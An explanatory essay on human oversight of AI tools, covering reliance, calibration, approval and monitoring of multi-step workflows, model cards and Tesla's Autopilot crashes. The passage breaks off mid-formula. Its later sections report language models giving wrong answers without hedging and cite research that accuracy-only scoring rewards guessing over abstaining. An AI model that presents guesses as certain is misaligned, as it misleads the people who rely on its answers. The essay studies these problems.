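# Knowing when not to rely on an AI tool: human oversight of work split into many automated steps

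## When relying on an AI tool goes wrong, and why splitting the work matters

Human oversight of AI means watching what an AI system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns and trains particular people to monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, agreed criteria or the law requires it. A senior radiologist who corrects an AI-written scan report is doing oversight, as is a programmer who reads machine-written code before it goes into a product. The EU's AI Act makes oversight compulsory for high-risk systems. Oversight works only if people can tell which outputs to accept and which to reject, and that depends heavily on the tool's design.

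The problem predates modern AI. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley divided failures in the use of automation into misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is over-reliance, in which people stop monitoring properly or let the machine's output bias their decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, and false alarms commonly cause it. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. When real fires are very rare, even a good detector gives mostly false alarms, and people learn to ignore it. In abuse, designers and managers automate functions without regard for the effect on human performance, and the operator is left with the remaining tasks. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, which is a reason not to blame every failure on a careless operator.

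Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, gives examples of each error. In a case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse occurred at paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

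### Reliance, automation bias and calibration

Research on AI mostly uses the terms over-reliance (accepting wrong outputs) and under-reliance (rejecting right ones). *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) describes appropriate reliance as accepting a system's advice when it is correct and overriding it when it is not. A translator relies appropriately on a machine draft if she keeps the good sentences and rewrites the one that mistranslates "savings bank" as "riverbank". The standard applies to each output separately, so someone who accepts everything from a tool that is right 98% of the time does not meet it, despite an excellent record, because they catch none of its mistakes.

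Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behavior, because either can occur without the other. An operator may trust a tool but leave it switched off because there is no time to set it up, while a clerk with a long queue may use a tool she does not much trust.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of checking for oneself. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience. People also accept wrong outputs because they have only ten seconds per case, or because the screen does not show the information they would need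 to object.

A tool is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it marks a hundred answers as 90% certain and about ninety of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level. (Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust and a machine's capabilities.) A well-calibrated tool can still be wrong often. It may give most of its answers at 60% confidence and get six in ten of those right, and the stated confidence is useful because readers then know to expect errors.

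### Three ways a tool can be the wrong choice

Sometimes the task lies outside the tool's conditions of use, meaning the inputs, settings and tasks for which somebody has shown that it works. Designers always assume some environment. The EDPS points out that carmakers sensibly design for temperatures in which people live, but that a self-driving car may depend on road markings that are worn away or missing. Limits like these exist before any particular case comes in, so a developer can write them down and software can enforce them. The EDPS holds that it is not enough for operators to know the limits, and that systems should also have safeguards that stop them from running outside their intended function.

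A tool can also suit a task in general but fail on a particular case. The EDPS gives the example of an automated welfare eligibility check in which an applicant's income records conflict with their declared income. No rule written in advance excludes this applicant, so the difficulty has to be detected while the case is being processed. The tool must then decline to answer (abstention) or pass the case to a person (deferral). The EDPS rejects as unfounded organisations' common assumption that this handover will happen, because even a system that registers high uncertainty may have no mechanism for it.

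The line between these two problems depends on how precisely the developer has stated the tool's conditions of use. For example, a blurred photograph of a receipt is outside those conditions if the developer has set a minimum resolution, but otherwise it is just a hard case.

The remaining danger depends less on how often the tool errs than on whether anyone could notice and repair a mistake in time. A tool that is right 70% of the time may do very well for first drafts that an expert will rewrite, while one that is right 99.9% of the time may be a bad choice for sending payments that nobody can recall. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) uses the phrase "notification rather than control" for software that consults a person only after taking an irreversible action.

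Having a person present does not always prevent an accident either. In 1996 an automated Washington Metro train with an operator aboard ran past the platform at Shady Grove, its last station, and struck a parked train about 470 feet beyond, killing the operator. The safety issues in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Railroad Accident Report* include the transit authority's decision to eliminate routine manual driving across the system.

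Strictly irreversible actions may be fairly rare. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions that customers' software took through its Claude models and classed only 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But Claude did the classifying, and almost half of the traffic was software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo. Even a reversible action stays in place until somebody notices that it was wrong. A silent error, which triggers no warning and passes the available checks, can therefore do damage even when it is reversible.

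### Why people split the work

Workflow decomposition means splitting a job into steps whose results feed later steps. In a fact-checking example from He and colleagues, the claim is that the General Agreement on Trade in Services is a treaty meant to extend the multilateral trading system to services, and that all members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) are parties to it. Their system splits this into three smaller claims: that the agreement is a treaty, that its purpose is the one stated, and that all WTO members have joined. It retrieves documents and reaches a verdict for each claim, then combines the verdicts. Each verdict is a sub-decision, a choice within one step that affects the final result. If any of the smaller claims is false, the whole claim is false.

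Splitting work into steps comes partly from crowdsourcing. To get better text from many online workers, researchers divided complex writing and editing into finding a problem, fixing it and verifying the fix. With AI, the designer may set the steps in advance or leave them to an agent, an AI system that plans and carries out several steps itself, often using other software. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of filing receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and the vendor, assigns a category and files the expense in the company's system. If the system flags a hotel bill as above the nightly limit, the agent may add a step nobody foresaw, such as looking up the expense policy, and may pause to ask before it does.

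Companies split work among AI agents for practical reasons, such as speed and reuse. Project Nemo, which the insurer Allianz launched in Australia in July 2025, handles claims for food that spoils in a power cut. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, it uses seven agents. One plans the workflow, one protects data, and four others check the coverage, confirm that there was a storm, look for fraud and calculate the payment. An audit agent then summarises their decisions for an employee, who decides whether to pay. The agents' steps take under five minutes, and claims that used to wait for days now take one day or less. Staff can spend the time saved on harder cases, and Allianz expects to adapt the separate agents to other products, such as travel delay insurance, without rebuilding everything.

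The arrangement also changes what the employee at the end decides. She has the final word, but she works from a summary of choices the software has already made about coverage, weather and fraud. The EDPS says of automated systems in general that an output on a screen often rests on a series of intermediate decisions, and that a person who accepts it mainly because it came from the system has, in effect, let the system decide. Allianz reports how much time Nemo saves but not how often reviewers overturn a recommendation.

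### A claims office with eight steps

An invented claims office makes the scale of the problem easier to see. It handles 1,000 claims a day, and each claim passes through eight automated steps. The software

1. reads the customer's documents,
2. finds the policy,
3. checks that the policy covers this kind of loss,
4. compares the stated cause with outside records such as weather data,
5. searches for earlier claims on the same loss,
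6. scores the claim for fraud,
7. calculates the payment,
8. drafts the decision.

Each step is right 98% of the time.

Splitting the work into steps should, in principle, help the person who checks it. "Was the policy in force on the day of the storm?" is an easier question than "Should we pay this claim?", and the evidence for it fits on one screen. He and colleagues explain the reasoning behind this expectation. The sequence of steps shows a user how the system arrived at its answer, and the documents behind each step let the user verify that step separately. A reviewer can also learn that the software reads dates well but judges fraud badly, and rely on it accordingly. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for trust that attaches to a particular function instead of the whole system, and they expect it to reduce both misuse and disuse.

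However, checking every step of every claim means 8,000 checks a day, which would take about 133 hours at one minute each. A minute is plenty of time to check a date, but assessing a suspicion of fraud would probably take longer.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents make the volume worse by producing intermediate actions and results faster than anyone can meaningfully review them, across components that may change or disappear. Users end up approving one request after another and stop paying close attention, a problem called approval fatigue. The paper links this to an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which operators lose the skill to intervene as the machine takes over more of the work. Anthropic's usage data fit this concern about volume. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of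 actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, and one of the company's two explanations is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

Both expectations can be true. Splitting the work may well make each check easier while making it impossible to do all of them, and an office that counts on easier checks still has to decide what to do when it can't check everything.

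### Approving, monitoring and auditing

The remedy is usually called "human in the loop", a term that covers very different jobs. A person may approve each action before it happens, monitor the work with the power to intervene, or audit it afterwards.

In principle, approving each action gives the most control, because nothing happens without a person's consent. In the claims office, it also takes 133 hours a day and makes every claim wait. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests shortening the wait by holding back only the steps that depend on the action awaiting approval. The office could keep comparing weather records while a person considers the coverage, but it would have to hold the payment. A person can also approve a whole plan at once, which reduces the number of requests. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has a mode in which the user reviews and edits the whole intended sequence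 before anything happens. The person then judges the strategy instead of each step, and a step in a sound plan can still be carried out badly.

With monitoring, the software proceeds by default while a person watches and can stop or correct it. Users of Claude Code appear to move toward monitoring as they gain experience. Anthropic found that newcomers let the tool run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% among people with 750 sessions. Over a similar span of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of the tool's turns to around 9%. The company thinks users are switching from approving every action to stepping in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how many errors users failed to stop, and part of the change may just be users turning off manual approval because they found it tiresome.

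In an audit, somebody at the claims office works through the records for a sample of yesterday's claims, when the money may already have been paid out. The EDPS therefore regards real-time oversight as the most consequential kind, because a person can still act before the output takes effect. But Gaube and colleagues point out that some faults appear only in aggregate, over days or weeks, which favours slower methods. For example, a reviewer looking at a single claim can't see that the fraud step flags honest claimants from one district twice as often as those from other districts.

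In practice, people combine these methods and begin before the software has done anything. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The developers watched agents at work and reviewed the results, but they also set limits in advance and planned the work with the agent. The sample is small and consists of heavy users, so it is better evidence of what oversight can include than of how common each part is. Monitoring and auditing also require a way to stop the software and a record of what it did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues) accordingly lists interruptibility and auditability as separate principles for managing agents, alongside human oversight.

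Allianz divides work between software and people differently for different products. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* describes how, for spoiled food claims in Australia, an employee decides on payment, experienced claims handlers take the claims that might be rejected, and managers' dashboards compare the software's outputs with the outcomes of claims. For pet insurance in Germany, the software sends uncertain cases to human experts, and in 2025 it processed 49.7% of claims with no human step. In those claims, an error that the software did not register as uncertain could come to light only through later monitoring, an audit or a customer's complaint.

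## Stating and enforcing the conditions of use

To keep a tool within its conditions of use, people have to know where those conditions end, and they can't learn this from an overall accuracy figure. In the invented claims office, the first step reads 1,000 customer documents a day and misreads 20, so it is 98% accurate. Suppose 900 of the documents are typed and 100 are handwritten, and the software misreads five typed ones and 15 handwritten ones. Its accuracy is then more than 99% on typed documents but only 85% on handwritten ones. A reviewer who knows only the 98% figure has no reason to check the handwritten documents more carefully.

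### Finding where performance drops

To find such differences, a developer groups test cases by features that might affect the result, such as the language of a document, the quality of a photo or the kind of loss, and measures the success rate for each group. Somebody then has to decide how much of a drop is too much. That depends on the consequences of a mistake, so an 85% success rate might be fine for sorting the post but unacceptable for reading bank details.

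Testing each type of case separately takes a lot of data. If a developer tests 100 handwritten documents and the software reads 85 correctly, the true rate could easily be seven points higher or lower. Ten kinds of claim, four kinds of document and five languages make 200 combinations, and testing each one even to that precision would take 20,000 documents with known answers. Developers therefore test some combinations and guess at the rest. They can also miss a type because nobody thought of it.

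Once the office knows about the handwriting problem, it can record the problem in writing, teach the staff about it, or have the software send every handwritten document to a clerk.

### Model cards and the duty to disclose limits

Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the best-known written format for conditions of use, the model card, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained model and states its intended uses, its out-of-scope uses, and its performance for different groups and conditions. One of their example cards, for software that detects smiles in photographs, warns against using the software to infer emotion, because the people who labelled the images judged only what a face looked like. The card also shows that the software's "smiling" labels are wrong much more often for older men than for other groups.

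Model cards are mostly voluntary, and developers tend to neglect the sections that matter most here, which cover limitations and evaluation. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 cards from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and found that developers filled in the section on training far more often than these two.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to supply instructions for use. These must state the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or put people's health, safety or rights at risk. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for particular groups and the input data the system needs. Another article requires the organisation using the system to follow these instructions, so a limit stated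 there has more force than one on a model card. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

The United States adopted a disclosure rule for health software and is about to drop most of it. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, or ONC (2024), included the rule in its certification rules for electronic health records, and it covered predictive tools, such as an alert that a patient may be developing sepsis. The rule was meant to let users judge for themselves whether a tool was fair, valid, effective and safe, according to the law firm Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). From January 2025, developers had to make 31 items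 of information available, including who paid for the tool, which patients it was for, how well it performed, and the uses they cautioned against.

ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a deregulatory rule completed in October, removes this requirement from 28 December 2026. The proposed version would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, and the final rule removes 14. The final rule still removes the AI disclosures, although a large majority of the public comments on them opposed the change, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule.

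The agency argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while caring for patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that other rules should cover the safety of algorithms. Nonalgorithmic accepts the first point, and I also doubt that a nurse on a night shift would read 31 items about a sepsis alert. But the paper replies that the main readers were a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams, who could ask for the card before a tool went live and later compare the vendor's promises with the results.

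That makes the card less useful as a warning at the bedside, but a procurement team needs this kind of detail. Hospitals can still demand the information in their contracts, though small hospitals may find it hard to insist on this.

Even a good card can't replace local records. Nonalgorithmic describes a pilot in which AI helps Medicare, the US health insurer for older people, decide whether to authorise treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review raised the figure to 84%, so the clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The AI may have been right to leave some of those to a person. Such results depend on the cases and the reviewers, so a hospital or insurer has to keep its own records to learn them.

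### Driver assistance and the Williston crash

Cars are an example of what can happen when a maker states a limit but does not enforce it. A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work, which may include types of road, speeds, weather, times of day and particular areas. In testimony to the US Senate, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) noted that the availability of a person in the car can also limit the domain. This matters for Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises.

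NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) describes a crash near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. A Tesla Model S was on a highway with Autopilot on when a truck turned across its path. The car hit the truck, and the Tesla's driver died. The highway had four lanes and occasional intersections. According to Axios' *Tesla's safeguards 'lacking' in self-driving car crash* (2017), the car's collision systems were not built to detect crossing traffic.

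Tesla had told owners not to use Autopilot on roads like this, but the software allowed automated steering there at up to 90 miles an hour, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Says Tesla Automation Contributed to 2016 Fatal Florida Crash* (2017). "In this crash, Tesla's system worked as designed," said NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt. The second condition, that the driver stay attentive, was no better enforced. HackerNoon's *Was Tesla responsible for the 2016 Autopilot crash?* quotes the NTSB's finding that the car let the driver stay in automated mode for almost six minutes while it detected no hands on the wheel.

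The board concluded that the driver had relied too much on the automation and had not understood its limits. It wanted cars to enforce those limits by detecting the type of road and allowing automated features only on suitable ones. It also asked the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to find a way to verify that manufacturers had built in such restrictions. The board later repeated that request, and NHTSA (2020) was still replying to it nearly three years after the original report.

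Tesla made its warnings stricter by shortening the time a driver's hands could be off the wheel before an alert, and by making that time depend partly on the type of road, according to ETSC's *US report urges better safeguards for automated cars following Tesla crash investigation*. Drivers could still use the system on unsuitable roads. Tesla argued that limits on where a system can be used did not apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use them. In March 2019, another Tesla driver using Autopilot died in a similar crash, when the car struck a truck crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida.

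General Motors built the conditions of use into Super Cruise. When it launched in 2017, the system worked only on about 130,000 miles of mapped, limited-access freeways in the United States and Canada, and a camera checked whether the driver was watching the road.

Tesla took a partial step in this direction in December 2023, when it recalled about two million cars in the United States after the regulator found that Autopilot's controls might not prevent misuse. A software update added more prominent alerts and extra checks for drivers who used automated steering away from controlled-access highways. Within months the regulator was investigating whether the update was adequate. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part. That part of the remedy therefore enforced the conditions of use weakly at best.

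### When a lock is worth its cost

A warning depends on a person who may not have read it, may have forgotten it or may think that this case is an exception, while a lock works even when nobody is paying attention. The European Data Protection Supervisor holds that it is not enough for operators to know a system's limits. The Williston case fits this view, since Tesla had published the relevant limit and the driver crossed it anyway.

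However, software can enforce only the limits it can measure. A car can check its position against a map of freeways, but it has no simple test for "traffic that might do something odd". In the claims office, software can recognise handwriting fairly reliably, but identifying "claims with an unusual cause" would be almost as hard as judging the claims. A lock also doesn't prevent failures inside the permitted area. Ford's BlueCruise allows hands-free driving only on approved highways, yet in 2024 two Ford cars using it on such roads hit stationary vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people.

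Locks also block valid uses. If the claims office sends all 100 handwritten documents to a clerk, it prevents 15 mistakes a day, assuming the clerk makes none, but the software would have read the other 85 correctly. At one minute per document, that is nearly seven minutes of work for each mistake prevented. The work is worthwhile if a misreading leads to a wrong payment, but wasted if the next step would have caught it. If a warning replaced the lock and clerks checked a random half of the documents, they would spend half the time and catch about half the mistakes.

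People resist locks that get in their way too often. For the 1974 model year, US regulators effectively required most new cars not to start until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. A bag of groceries on the passenger seat could stop the engine from starting. Many owners disconnected the device, and before the end of 1974 Congress had barred regulators from requiring it. The lock failed even though seat belts save lives. Similarly, if an office locks out too many good documents, clerks might, for instance, hurriedly retype handwritten forms to get them through.

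GM later announced plans to extend Super Cruise to about 750,000 miles of road. Some of that growth came from better technology, but it also suggests how much driving a cautious lock can exclude. A lock makes most sense when software can measure the condition and a person would probably notice the problem too late, as in the Williston crash. When the boundary is vague and users have time to judge, a specific warning may work better.

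### Why general-purpose models resist a boundary

A driver-assistance system has one job, so its makers can at least list the roads it is meant for, but a general-purpose language model may be used for tasks as different as drafting a contract and debugging a spreadsheet. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (Google DeepMind, 2026) discuss how hard it is even to choose a list of skills to report. One European classification of occupational skills has about 14,000 entries. Testing each with 100 cases would take about 1.4 million tests, and the developer would have to repeat them for the next model.

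Users can't rely on common sense to fill the gaps in a shorter list, because models are "jagged": they do very well on some hard tasks and fail at some that most people find easy. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples of people predicting, from a model's answer to one question, how it would do on another. When the stakes were high, more capable models sometimes did worse on the questions people would choose to give them, because good answers in one area led people to expect too much in another.

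Morris and colleagues propose comparing a model with people on each skill. For each task, they subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation of human scores, capping extreme values. In their worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 1.02 below it in visual reasoning. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 above the average in mathematics and 0.47 above it in visual reasoning. A card with a warning against using the model for visual puzzles would have needed rewriting after one generation.

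They also combine the scores into a single index of jaggedness, the standard deviation across tasks, which fell from 1.50 to 0.91 between the two models. The index may help researchers follow trends, but it is little use to someone deciding whether to hand over a task. It does not identify the weak skills, and a model that is equally bad at everything scores zero, the lowest possible jaggedness.

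Differences can be just as large within a single workplace. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines the coding agents that the company's own researchers use. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures, which cover 1 August to 18 October. Without human intervention, agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems. The estimate was only 25% for tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models, so an average of the two rates would mislead anyone doing either job.

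Success also varied with the length of the task and changed quickly over time.

| Time the task would take a person | Agents' success, March 2026 | Agents' success, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they gave to agents, so the rise does not measure improvement in the agents alone. Researchers' choice of tasks could also affect the success rates by type of task. If they already keep the hardest serving code for themselves, an agent given all the serving code would succeed less than 25% of the time. A success rate also does not show how many of the failures were obvious. Someone who can quickly test the code may be happy to let an agent try, even if it succeeds only one time in four.

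A company can reduce the problem by limiting what the product does. The claims office might use a general-purpose model but give it only typed receipts, ask it only for the date, vendor and amount, and give it no way to make payments. The office then has to test the model only on that job, rather than map everything it can do. But it loses much of the flexibility that made the model attractive.

### Teaching users where a tool fails

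When software can't enforce a limit, users have to learn it. Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested how well people do this in *Beyond Accuracy* (2019). Participants played factory inspectors who repeatedly chose whether to accept an AI's advice and learned from feedback where it went wrong. They did better when the AI's errors followed a simple rule based on few features, and when the AI failed consistently in the conditions the rule described. A second 2019 paper by Bansal and colleagues found that an update can make an AI more accurate but make the user and AI perform worse together, if the new version fails where users have learned to trust the old one.

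People in that first experiment had to discover the pattern for themselves. Hussein Mozannar and colleagues automated the teaching in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023). Their method finds groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little, and a language model describes each group. Users then practise on examples with feedback. When people looked for traffic lights in poor-quality road images, this training raised their accuracy with the AI by about 5%. Advice on when to trust the AI, given without the training, made people slower and less accurate. In a second task, answering questions with the help of a language model, training did not clearly help.

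Simple descriptions of an AI's performance can help too, at least when they are specific. In a 2023 study with 225 participants, Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong told people how an AI performed on particular kinds of case. The tasks were spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. The descriptions could improve the combined accuracy of person and AI, both by helping people notice the AI's failures and by encouraging them to accept its answer where it was strong.

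General training has had less encouraging results. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a business problem chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI reached the right answer, compared with 70% of those who used GPT-4 and 60% of those who used it after an overview of how to prompt it. The overview taught people to use the tool and may have made them more confident in it, without helping them recognise this kind of problem.

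A more recent trial, by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues in 2025, involved 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half of them received AI advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Their diagnostic accuracy was about 73%, against 85% for the doctors whose advice contained no planted errors. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the training helped, but it does show that bad advice still made doctors considerably less accurate after 20 hours of general instruction.

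### Notices that the tool "can make mistakes"

The easiest way to state a limit is a standing notice. Microsoft's gallery of designs meant to encourage appropriate reliance includes an example from the chatbot HuggingChat, which displayed "Generated content may be inaccurate or false" beside its prompt box. Because the notice applies equally to every answer, it doesn't help readers tell a good answer from a bad one.

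In the claims office, a general notice might persuade a clerk to recheck one document in ten at random. She would then recheck about 98 correct documents to find about two of the 20 daily mistakes. If the notice made her distrust the software more broadly, she would reject more of its readings, both wrong and correct.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson asked 400 participants to answer logic questions or estimate quantities in images. Participants then saw a language model's advice and could change their answers. Some saw a disclaimer with the advice, and others saw one of two other interventions. The interventions reduced over-reliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, because people also rejected good advice. This was a short online experiment, and people who see the same notice every day for a year may stop noticing it.

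Displaying how competent a system is may also wrongly transfer responsibility and risk to its users, according to the design studio Projects by IF. A developer who writes "check important information" tells users to check without giving them the time or evidence to do it. The claims office could write a more useful notice, because it already knows that the software misreads about one handwritten document in seven. Showing that figure only when a handwritten document comes up would direct the clerk to the documents that contain 15 of the day's 20 mistakes.

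## Detecting that a case is beyond the tool

The software in the invented claims office misreads 20 documents each day. Five of them are typed, so a warning about handwriting won't help anyone find them. One might have a coffee stain over the date, and another might give two dates that could each be the date of the loss. The software has to detect problems like these while processing the document.

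The software reads a date from a document, estimates the chance that the date is right, and compares this estimate with a threshold, such as 94%. If the estimate is above the threshold, the claim goes ahead with that date; otherwise the software abstains or defers to a clerk. Abstaining may be enough for a chatbot, whose user can look elsewhere, but a claim can't go ahead without a date, so the office needs the clerk. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, survey systems with further options, such as asking the user a question or looking something up. They also warn that fixed thresholds, though simple, are brittle.

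### Estimating the chance of being right

The easiest estimate to get is the model's own probability. Software that sorts claims by cause might give storm 0.90, burst pipe 0.07 and flood 0.03. A language model calculates a probability for each piece of text it writes, but that measures how likely the wording is, not whether it is true. "5 March" and "March 5" split the probability between them although they mean the same thing, and a popular misconception can score highly. Some services also don't provide these probabilities. A classifier, such as the claims software, must divide 100% among the causes on its list. If builders next door cut a cable and the customer's food spoiled, software that lists only storms, burst pipes and floods may give storm 0.95.

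Developers can instead ask a model to state its confidence, or look for hedges such as "I think" in its answer. This can be done with any model, but the stated confidence is itself generated text and may not match how often the model is right. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested part of the problem by giving nine models simulated forecasts and asking them to choose a phrase for each, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same phrase for the same forecast, but their phrases didn't reliably follow the order of the numbers, especially when they had to describe how uncertain a forecast was. Giving them the exact summary figures did not solve this, so they seem to have trouble turning numbers into words. Six of the nine models were small, with eight billion parameters or fewer.

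Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, groups the answers by meaning, so that differences in wording don't matter, and measures how spread out the groups are. The entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over the groups, where p is the share of answers in each group. Ten answers that all mean 5 March give zero. Eight for 5 March and two for 5 May give 0.72 bits, and an even split gives 1 bit. The method takes several times as much computation as asking once, and it misses any error that the model repeats. If a receipt says 03/05 and the model reads it as 3 May every time, the entropy is zero even if the shop meant 5 March.

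Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will include the right one. Suppose the office wants the set to include the true cause of a claim 90% of the time. It takes 99 past claims whose causes it knows, ranks the probabilities the software gave to the true causes from highest to lowest, and takes the 90th. If that value is 0.15, the set for a new claim includes every cause the software gives a probability of at least 0.15. A claim with storm at 0.60, burst pipe at 0.30 and flood at 0.10 would get the set "storm or burst pipe", and the office could send it to a person because the set contains more than one cause.

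The guarantee holds even for a poor model, which produces larger sets, but it depends on new claims coming from the same mix as the old ones. The 90% is also an average over all claims. If a tenth of claims are handwritten, the sets could include the true cause for 95% of typed claims and only 45% of handwritten ones, and the overall figure would still be 90%. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the claims with only one candidate, which nobody would check.

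These methods can all fail on cases unlike anything in the model's training data, because the model may assign a high probability to a wrong answer, state high confidence in it and repeat it ten times. Developers also try to detect unfamiliar inputs directly, for example by turning each training document into a list of numerical features and measuring how far a new document is from all of them. This could catch a form in an unexpected language, or a photo of a freezer where the receipt should be. But it can also flag unfamiliar documents that are easy to read, and miss problems in familiar ones, such as a genuine receipt for a freezer that the customer sold last year.

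In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) describe methods for estimating confidence on single questions as mature and well benchmarked, but those for confidence over many steps as much less settled. Even on single questions, recent models could still improve a lot.

### Calibration and abstention in recent models

To be useful, a confidence estimate must be well calibrated and also lower for wrong answers than for right ones. If the claims software gave every document an estimate of 98%, it would be perfectly calibrated, since it is right 98% of the time, but a clerk could not use that number to find the 20 mistakes. Zhang and colleagues report that methods with good calibration across many questions often do poorly at distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question.

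*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 leading models on 200 questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer given at 90% confidence scores 0.81, while one given at 60% scores 0.36. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models did worse than random guessing with honestly stated odds. Two did better than the human tester. Larger models and more reasoning generally helped, but newer models were not always better calibrated.

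Users rarely ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage, so they see only the hedges it adds unprompted. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, measured these hedges in five models whose weights anyone can download, including Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They wrote 142 factual questions in two versions, one complete and one missing a detail the reader needs. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led was changed to ask which tribe "this chief" led. In most of these cases, the sensible response is to ask who is meant.

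The models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of the incomplete questions. They answered the rest, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% of their answers to complete questions. Of all the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge. Hedges appeared in 27.3% of wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The models' wording had an AUROC of 0.56, which means that a randomly chosen wrong answer would sound less certain than a randomly chosen right one roughly 56% of the time. Chance would give 50%.

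The researchers ran these models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so they might do better with more reasoning. Using a larger model seems a poor remedy by itself. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) cites earlier findings that larger models are not necessarily better calibrated on unfamiliar inputs, and that small models trained to abstain sometimes do so better than models ten times their size.

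### Why scoring rules reward guessing

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argues that the usual tests give developers a reason not to train models to abstain. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or blank one, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. An earlier version of the argument, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

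On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all the questions and got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in the question itself. To make a model answer only when its chance of being right, p, exceeds a target t, the test subtracts t/(1 − t) points for each error. The expected score from answering is then

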